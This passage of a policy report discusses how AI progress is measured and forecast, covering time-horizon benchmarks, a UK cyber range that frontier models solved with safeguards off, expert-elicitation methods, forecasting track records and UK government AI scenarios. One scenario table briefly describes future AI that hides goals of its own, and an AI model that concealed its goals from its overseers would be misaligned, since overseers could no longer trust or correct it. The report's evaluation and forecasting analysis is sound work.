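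AISI did not announce a third doubling time, saying it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. That was statistically right, because two points are too few to tell, but it gave planners little to use. AISI could have given a probability for each explanation, or a range for the horizon a year later, which others could then have checked.

AISI describes the February figure as an internal estimate, so a company that relied on the published report that month was planning with a rate that AISI's analysts had already abandoned. In the December report, AISI had at least hinted at this by calling eight months an upper bound.

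AISI changed its view twice in six months without market feedback. It could do so because it had fixed the test conditions in advance. It used the same tasks and, in its later analysis, the same limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. This made it hard to dismiss a surprising result as a change in the test. AISI also cited METR's similar doubling time as support. That result is useful confirmation because it comes from different tasks, but it is only partly independent, since AISI uses METR's method and both organisations test many of the same models.

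### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, an institute needs tasks that the model fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The logistic curve shows why. In its simplest form, the chance of success at a task of length L is

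p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where H is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 12 hours and a model completes 90% of them. The formula then gives H = 12 × 9^(1/b). If b is 2, the horizon is 36 hours. If b is 1, it is 108 hours. The analyst learns b from the pattern of failures, and a model this good hardly fails at anything. The two answers are almost 13 months of progress apart if d is eight months, and they come from the same result on the longest tasks.

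METR (2026) found in March that errors in the human timings also probably inflate the 50% horizons of the best models near the edge of the task set. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A jump at the top of the chart, which would interest a government most, is therefore the least certain result.

Capping the tokens a model can use is one way to keep it measurable. Without the 2.5-million limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon for the newest models because they succeeded too often. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what the new ones can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, and thinks that performance would keep improving beyond that. A capped test can therefore be a good guide to the rate of progress but not to how dangerous a model is today, so a minister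 who wants to know both needs two different tests.

METR has chosen to build harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

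Adding longer tasks keeps a test set useful for only a limited time. If the hardest new tasks are eight times as long as the current horizon, the horizon will reach their length after three doublings, which is one year when the doubling time d is four months. Timing people on longer tasks is also expensive. For a 100-hour task, METR would have to pay each person for two and a half weeks of work, and it needs several people who finish.

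AISI's third approach is to build more realistic ranges. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps for five months on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

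AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the cyber range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

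The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. So the prediction may have failed partly because the range was easier than AISI intended. The NCSC, which had helped review the design, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it advised British organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

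Whether AISI's prediction was bad depends on how confident AISI was. If it gave the range a 60% chance of lasting the year, the error needs little explanation, but if it gave 95%, it should look for a fault in its reasoning. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the surprise, saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A range like this is a poor basis for a trend line because success went from never to always between one model and the next, which shows when the capability appeared but not how quickly it improved. However, its results are easy to understand: a network administrator knows what it means to lose control of a network but has no similar sense of what a rise in an 80% time horizon means.

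### From test tasks to real work

Even an accurate horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between fields. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR has found similar exponential trends across fields, so such a gap may be a delay rather than a permanent limit. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 40 to 100 means a delay of 21 to 27 months.

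Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady pace would appear to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down. The usual assumption held fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range, which is reassuring for today's models because their horizons are already longer. No data can confirm it for tasks longer than those in the set.

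The largest gap may be between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. Developers train models by rewarding correct solutions, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

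The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference has misled forecasters. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This evidence matters because it concerns the work that the benchmarks are meant to represent. But the period is short, and the companies decide which data to release. Staff may also hand over harder and vaguer tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

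By contrast, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Both findings can be true, since scores on well-defined tasks can accelerate while performance on messy work improves slowly.

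How much a ministry should trust the trend depends on what it is forecasting. An attacker who wants control of a network knows at once whether an attempt has worked, so hacking resembles the tasks on which progress has been fastest. A labour ministry that wants to know when AI will be able to run a social worker's caseload should trust the trend much less.

Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The UN scientific panel noted in its Preliminary Report in July that government experts also depend on developers for test data. Publishing results for more models on the same tasks would not solve this if companies keep their strongest models internal.

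The UN panel's evidence also shows that what a trend can forecast depends heavily on the type of measure. The length of software tasks that models can complete has no built-in ceiling, whereas scores on Humanity's Last Exam do. If those scores kept rising at the pace the panel reports, they would reach 100% in about two more years. The exam would then stop being informative, and we could infer little from that date about what models could do by then.

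### A scale with five levels

Ministries of education and labour also need to know about abilities that nobody measures in hours. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, cover nine: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to the full range of human ability. Experts assign the levels by combining benchmark results with their own judgement. Their judgement matters most for abilities such as social interaction that have few good benchmarks.

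The first edition placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. An official with no technical training can understand these ratings and compare them with what a job or a school subject requires. They also cover weaknesses that a chart of software tasks leaves out. For example, a system that is excellent at finding flaws in code may be unable to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. The OECD has since used the indicators as a basis for scenarios.

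The drawback of this clarity is that a system can improve a great deal without changing level. Suppose one level of a hypothetical cyber scale covered tasks that take anywhere from one hour to a 40-hour week. Crossing it would take 5.3 doublings, or about 25 months at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. The official rating would stay the same for those two years, and then a small further improvement would raise it. Such a scale would not have shown AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7.

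A rating that rarely changes is useful for some decisions because it is less likely to respond to noise. A school curriculum, for example, should not change whenever a new model scores a few points higher. But a cyber agency would find such a rating useless as a warning. The OECD could reduce this problem by publishing the evidence behind each rating and how close the experts think AI is to the next level.

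The OECD released the indicators as a first version and plans to update them as AI develops and better benchmarks appear. Frequent updates would shorten the delay but would not make the levels narrower. Each update would also require expert judgement, so if a new group of experts interprets "level 4" more generously than the last, the rating will rise without any change in the technology. AISI can guard against that by rerunning an old model on the same tasks. The OECD would have to ask the new experts to rate the old systems as well.

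## Expert elicitation: turning judgement into numbers

The OECD's experts rate existing AI systems, but ministries also need judgements about systems that nobody has built and so nobody can test. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain and combine experts' judgements, often as probabilities. Because the answers are numbers, they can later be compared with events.

In a public consultation, the government publishes a proposal, anyone may reply, and officials read the replies for arguments and for signs of who would gain or lose. Ten thousand identical letters show how strongly a group feels about a rule, but they hardly change the probability that a model will have a given capability by 2028. An opinion poll describes a population. If 40% of the AI researchers in a sample expect a capability by 2030, the margin of error applies to the share of all AI researchers who expect it, not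 to the probability that the capability will arrive. In an elicitation, experts' answers serve as imperfect evidence about the world, so the organisers need to know how accurate each expert is and whether the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. In an early experiment they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires without meeting as a group. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, but by the fifth questionnaire the highest was about twice the lowest.

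In a typical Delphi exercise, a moderator sends every expert the same questions, and each replies alone with a number and a reason. The moderator then sends back the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the experts' reasons without their names, including the reasons for the most extreme answers. Everyone then answers again, and may keep their original answer. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers settle.

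Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change her mind without embarrassment. Experts who move towards the median because they have learnt something improve the forecast, but those who move because they dislike being outliers remove information and make the group look more certain than it should. A moderator cannot tell which has happened from the numbers alone, so a careful one also checks whether the experts changed their reasons.

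Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one. Many of these experiments used students and factual questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about forecasts a decade ahead.

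*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, applied the method to AI, with 272 experts rating 24 kinds of risk. They did so anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if current trends continued, and for five if cost-effective countermeasures were taken.

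GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining these figures into one because the categories overlap. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event. A minister who wants the overall probability has to ask the experts for it directly.

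The choice of experts matters as much as the procedure. Of the experts whose employer the study records, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. All were specialists in AI risk, and people who consider a risk negligible rarely specialise in it. Anonymous rounds reduce deference within a panel but cannot correct for bias in its membership.

### The IDEA protocol: discussion between two private estimates

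Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Unlike Delphi, which keeps experts apart, it lets them talk to each other, but only after each has given an answer.

In the first stage, each expert studies the question and answers alone. For a quantity, the organisers ask for four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first discourages experts from starting with a best guess and setting a narrow range around it.

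Suppose experts are asked to estimate the length of cyber task that AI will complete 80% of the time at the end of 2027. One expert answers 4 to 20 hours, with a best guess of 8 hours and 60% confidence in the range. Another may have given a 90% range, so the organisers convert all the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%. For the first expert, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The lower limit falls from 4 hours to about 2.7, and the upper limit rises from 20 to 24. This rule of thumb assumes nothing about the true shape of the expert's uncertainty, but it stops a range from looking more precise just because the expert gave it a lower confidence level.

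The experts then see all the answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, to share evidence and check that everyone understood the question the same way. For instance, one expert may have assumed that a person could give the AI hints, which would explain a much longer estimate. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these estimates, usually with a simple average.

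IDEA doesn't require experts to agree, so the final result can reflect real disagreement. A fluent speaker can still influence the others, but making the second estimate in private makes this easier to resist. In trials, IDEA's developers found that answers generally improved between rounds. For a ministry with a dozen experts and a poorly understood question, IDEA is probably a better choice than Delphi, because the experts can fix problems with the question as they discuss it. Delphi is easier to run with hundreds of people.

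### Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their test results

A plain average gives the best and worst experts equal influence. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, set out an alternative now known as the classical model. Each expert answers the client's questions and a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not.

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The analyst counts how the true values actually fell and measures the mismatch:

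D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that calibration requires. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, the information score, rises as the expert's ranges narrow. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

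In this invented example, three experts forecast when the NCSC will first confirm that AI carried out every stage of an attack on a British organisation. There are ten test questions, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
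| Final weight | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Probability of such an attack within two years | 30% | 90% | 45% |

The group's probability is 55% with equal weights and 35% with performance weights. The difference is due to Expert B, who gave the narrowest ranges but missed six of the ten true values, when a calibrated expert would expect to miss one. Multiplying the calibration and information scores stops her from gaining influence through confidence alone, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few.

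The test results of Experts A and C differ by a single answer, yet A's calibration score is almost three times C's. With so few questions, luck can decide which expert dominates the forecast. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, using some test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the group. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. That is good evidence that the weights measure something real, but it comes from test questions, and the quantities the clients wanted to know usually remained unknown.

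Good test questions for AI would be hard to find. An institute such as AISI could ask experts to predict results it has obtained but not published. This would favour people who understand current models, but it is less clear that they can judge what models will do in 2030.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest record. Its government has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), founded in 1988, took over the series from the Science and Technology Agency. The first survey covered 644 topics. The eleventh, published in 2019, covered 702 and drew more than 5,000 respondents.

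Each topic is a short statement that some technology will exist or come into use. Respondents rate its importance, estimate when it will happen, and state how well they know the subject. In a later round they see how others answered and can change their estimates. NISTEP has also asked specialists which topics from the early surveys had come true. Roughly two-thirds had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third fully.

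The gap between those shares depends on how generously "in part" is interpreted. A topic realised ten years late can also count, so the figures are a better measure of whether experts chose feasible technologies than of whether they got the dates right. Like the reviews of horizon scans, the checks leave out developments that nobody proposed.

Still, the Japanese programme shows that a public body can review its own forecasts for decades without market feedback. It could do this because it kept the original wording and because each new survey gave officials an occasion to look back at earlier ones. AI policy needs a shorter cycle, since a check after 20 years would come too late to help today's regulators.

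### Forecasts of AI and their results

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams, where they tried to persuade each other. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

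By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
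| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They also seem to have underestimated one cause of that progress, the growth in spending on training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on the largest training runs with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters' figures implied growth of 6 to 11% a year and the experts' 6 to 20%, whereas Epoch estimated 34 to 91%. Most of these "experts" did not specialise in AI, so the comparison is unfair to those who did.

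In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a later study that bore more directly on policy, about biosecurity risks from language models. The researchers had asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, when a model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median expert expected this after 2030. The non-profit SecureBio, which had helped to build the test of this skill, then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did about as well as such a team.

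The experts had also put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached that level. Their date was wrong by at least five years, but officials could still use the risk estimate to judge how seriously to take the news when it came. That estimate may also be wrong, and nobody can score it soon, because even at 1.5% a year, such a pandemic would most likely not occur within a decade.

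Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking more conditional questions of this kind. They point out that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help a decision-maker much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

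### A panel that answers again

One-off studies cannot show whether experts change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

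In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

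The conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is weak. According to a comment under the post, GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%, so luck could account for much of the jump. The forecast was still wrong, because the question counted the highest published score. To answer well, an expert had to predict the luckiest result as well as the typical one.

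Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

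The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to check. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so nearly all the growth the experts expected by December had appeared before the survey closed. Some of the surprise came from a delay in measurement, since Anthropic had revealed the model in April but METR did not add it to the chart until May.

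Together, these two medians also imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours at some point in 2030 would then mean doubling only every 29 to 39 months. Experts may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, such as limits on chips or training data, and the two medians need not describe any one person's view. But a ministry that used the 2030 date would be adopting a strong assumption that no one had stated.

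The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. They had been the more sceptical group in 2022, so officials should not assume that superforecasters are always more sceptical than experts. They have also revised their forecasts more than the experts have. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the panel predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the shift, because these averages compare the same people. Still, 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

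### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a method closer to a poll. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents did not discuss the questions or see each other's reasons. They estimated when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

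The combined date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The latest sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. The group published the results only in September 2026, although the opinions date from when reasoning models were three months old.

The same researchers gave 2098 as the date by which every occupation could be automated, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Some respondents may have thought of jobs in which customers want a human being, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a century. AI Impacts does not know the reason either. If a labour ministry quoted one date and a security ministry quoted the other, they would seem to disagree about AI even though both had used the same survey.

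### Have the experts been too slow?

Critics can make a strong case that experts underestimate AI progress. The XPT, the virology study and the programming forecasts all erred in this direction, and the AI Impacts date has moved closer in every survey. In 2021, skilled forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. If the error is this consistent, a government could simply make every expert date earlier.

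Question wording is one reason to be cautious about elicited forecasts. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the technology is the same. Answers can also be misreported, as happened with LEAP. One question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain of moderate progress, and expects 40% of the panel to see it differently, would put only 60% on "moderate". Outside readers found the error and the institute corrected both the report and the post, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

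The choice of questions also matters. Organisers like questions about benchmarks because they resolve quickly and without argument, but progress on benchmarks can be faster than progress in messier work, about which few forecasts have resolved. Experts do not underestimate progress in every technology. In the XPT, domain experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate only on AI. Adjusting all expert forecasts towards faster progress would have made the hydrogen forecast worse.

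The record also contains few independent cases. If the four AI outcomes in the XPT were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022. A forecaster who missed that would have missed all four outcomes, so the record is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

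In the XPT, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member, but even the median did not clearly beat the formula. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where a trend line is hard to beat. It therefore does not establish that extrapolation was more accurate than the forecasters on the AI questions. A new AI benchmark may also have only one or two results, which are too few to extrapolate from.

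Even with a long data series, forecasters have to choose which trend to extrapolate. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December. At AISI's estimate of 4.2 months, based on data since late 2024, it would reach six hours. The median expert's forecast was 3.4 hours, which matches the slower trend from the longer series.

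Track records cannot yet settle the larger disputes either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100 and found almost no correlation. Weighting those long-run estimates by accuracy, as in Cooke's method, should therefore change the group's answer little.

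## Scenarios: describing several futures without giving them odds

Experts who disagree about when a technology will arrive often also disagree about what would follow. Scenario builders start from this second disagreement, writing several coherent accounts of a later year and asking whether a policy would work in each. Analysts at RAND wrote such accounts for military planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell turned them into a business method around 1970. Shell could later compare its plans with its profits, but a government writing scenarios about AI has no such check, so its choice of futures and its use of them as the technology changes need close scrutiny.

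### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit the UK hosted that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in workshops and reviews. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out the method in four steps.

The team began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors both important and hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In the low outcome for capability, AI improves gradually and responds only when a person prompts it. In the high outcome, an early form of artificial general intelligence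 sets its own goals, improves itself and can act in the physical world. The office admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty were unrealistically few, but this kept the number of possible combinations to 32 (2⁵).

Thirty-two stories are too many to use, so the team then removed the combinations that made no sense. It used general morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of several variables and rule out combinations of states that cannot coexist. They compare outcomes two at a time instead of judging whole futures. With five axes, there are 40 pairs to compare.

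The method chapter has no list of the pairs that the team struck out, but the next edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the office thinks the uncertainties affect one another. An elimination step based on two of them could look like this:

| | Few workers replaced | Many workers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use of AI | Keep | Remove |
| Wide use of AI | Keep | Keep |

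Firms cannot replace large numbers of workers with systems they hardly use, so the analysts remove the top right-hand cell. They keep the combination of wide use and few job losses, because AI may help workers do more without taking over their jobs. If they add a third axis, such as low or high capability, the same decision removes two of the eight combinations. With all five axes, each pair they rule out removes eight of the 32 combinations.

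Each of these judgements therefore has a large effect, and each is open to argument. The office itself notes that even uneven use of AI could displace many people. If only banks and call centres adopted it, national use would be low but job losses could still be heavy. An analyst who gave weight to this would keep the pairing of low use with heavy job losses. The team ended with a shortlist of 13, and striking out as few as four pairs can cut 32 combinations to 13, provided each pair shares an outcome with the next. One mistaken judgement about a pair can therefore remove a whole group of possible futures, and readers who see only the finished scenarios cannot tell.

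Experts then voted on the 13 and chose five based on whether they considered them diverse and interesting enough, not on likelihood. The office had also left out any largely benign future and any new action by the British government, so that officials could test their own policies against each story. The mix of good and bad futures is therefore no guide to the odds. For example, none of the five original scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for international cooperation, but this may be a result of the selection rules and not a finding about diplomacy.

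### The revision of June 2026

The office warned in the first edition that parts of it might soon become dated. On 15 June 2026 it published a new set of scenarios, produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The PDF of the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives three dates for the earlier edition: "April 2024" in the contents entry for an annex, "April 2025" in the annex's heading, and "Jan. 2024" in the table below that heading. The earlier edition's cover is dated January 2024, and its text describes the most advanced AI as of October 2023. The web version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", and the chief scientific adviser's foreword to the new edition also gives April 2025 as the publication date. April 2024 matches none of these dates and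 is probably a mistake.

An official who opened the scenarios in May 2025 and assumed they were new was reading an account of AI from 18 months earlier, before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. The office replaced the published set less than 14 months later.

It kept the five original uncertainties with some changes and made the effect on jobs a sixth. Six axes would give 64 combinations, but the office describes no second elimination or vote. It rewrote the old scenarios, merged two of them and added one:

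| First edition | 2026 edition | Capability score, old and new | The world of 2030 in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1, then 1 | Progress slows after 2028, and AI mainly assists workers |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3, then 1 | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers benefit |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, 3 | AI can do most remote work, but people stay in charge and unemployment is stable |
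| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4, then 3 | Firms replace many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge; Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | 5 and 5, then 5 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides goals of its own |

The office added the "Augmented Growth" scenario to balance risks with opportunities, reversing its earlier decision to exclude favourable futures. It renamed "AI Disappoints" because it now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive.

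AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both have the lowest capability score, but they describe very different systems. The low end of the old scale was a system that waits for prompts. In Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cyber security, writes nearly all code, and has a basic ability to learn on the job. The Government Office for Science explains that a score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. It also reports that by 2026 AI agents could plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. Real systems had therefore passed the bottom of the old scale less than halfway to 2030.

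The workforce scenario shows most clearly why scores should not be compared between editions. Its capability score fell from 4 to 3, even though the first edition described capable but narrow systems and the second describes systems that match an average person at most cognitive tasks. The score could fall because the office defines 1 and 5 as the limits of what seems plausible for 2030 at the time of writing, and those limits had moved.

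Some of the axes also measure different things now. Shortages of chips and data have moved from access to capability. Misuse counted under "use" in 2023, but malicious use counts under "security" in 2026. A future in which AI systems work reliably and criminals use them widely could have scored well for safety on the old scale, but would lose points for security on the new one. The office's cut to the Knife's Edge scenario, from 4 for safety to 1, is therefore partly due to a darker story and perhaps partly due to the change in what the axis measures.

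The office published a table of changes, which is more than many forecasters do, but the table is incomplete. It omits the drops in the workforce scenario's capability score and in its safety score, which fell from 5 to 4. In the table, Slow Burn's access score rises from 1 to 2, but in the scenario itself the score is 3. A department that tested a plan against "capability 4" in 2025 cannot look up the equivalent in the new edition. If the office had also scored its old scenarios on the new scale, readers could have seen how far its view had moved.

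One piece of evidence for the update may also need correcting. The office writes that, according to METR, the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 12-hour figure matches METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. But METR's January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from March 2023, so the office may have the starting year wrong, unless it used a later model with a similar score.

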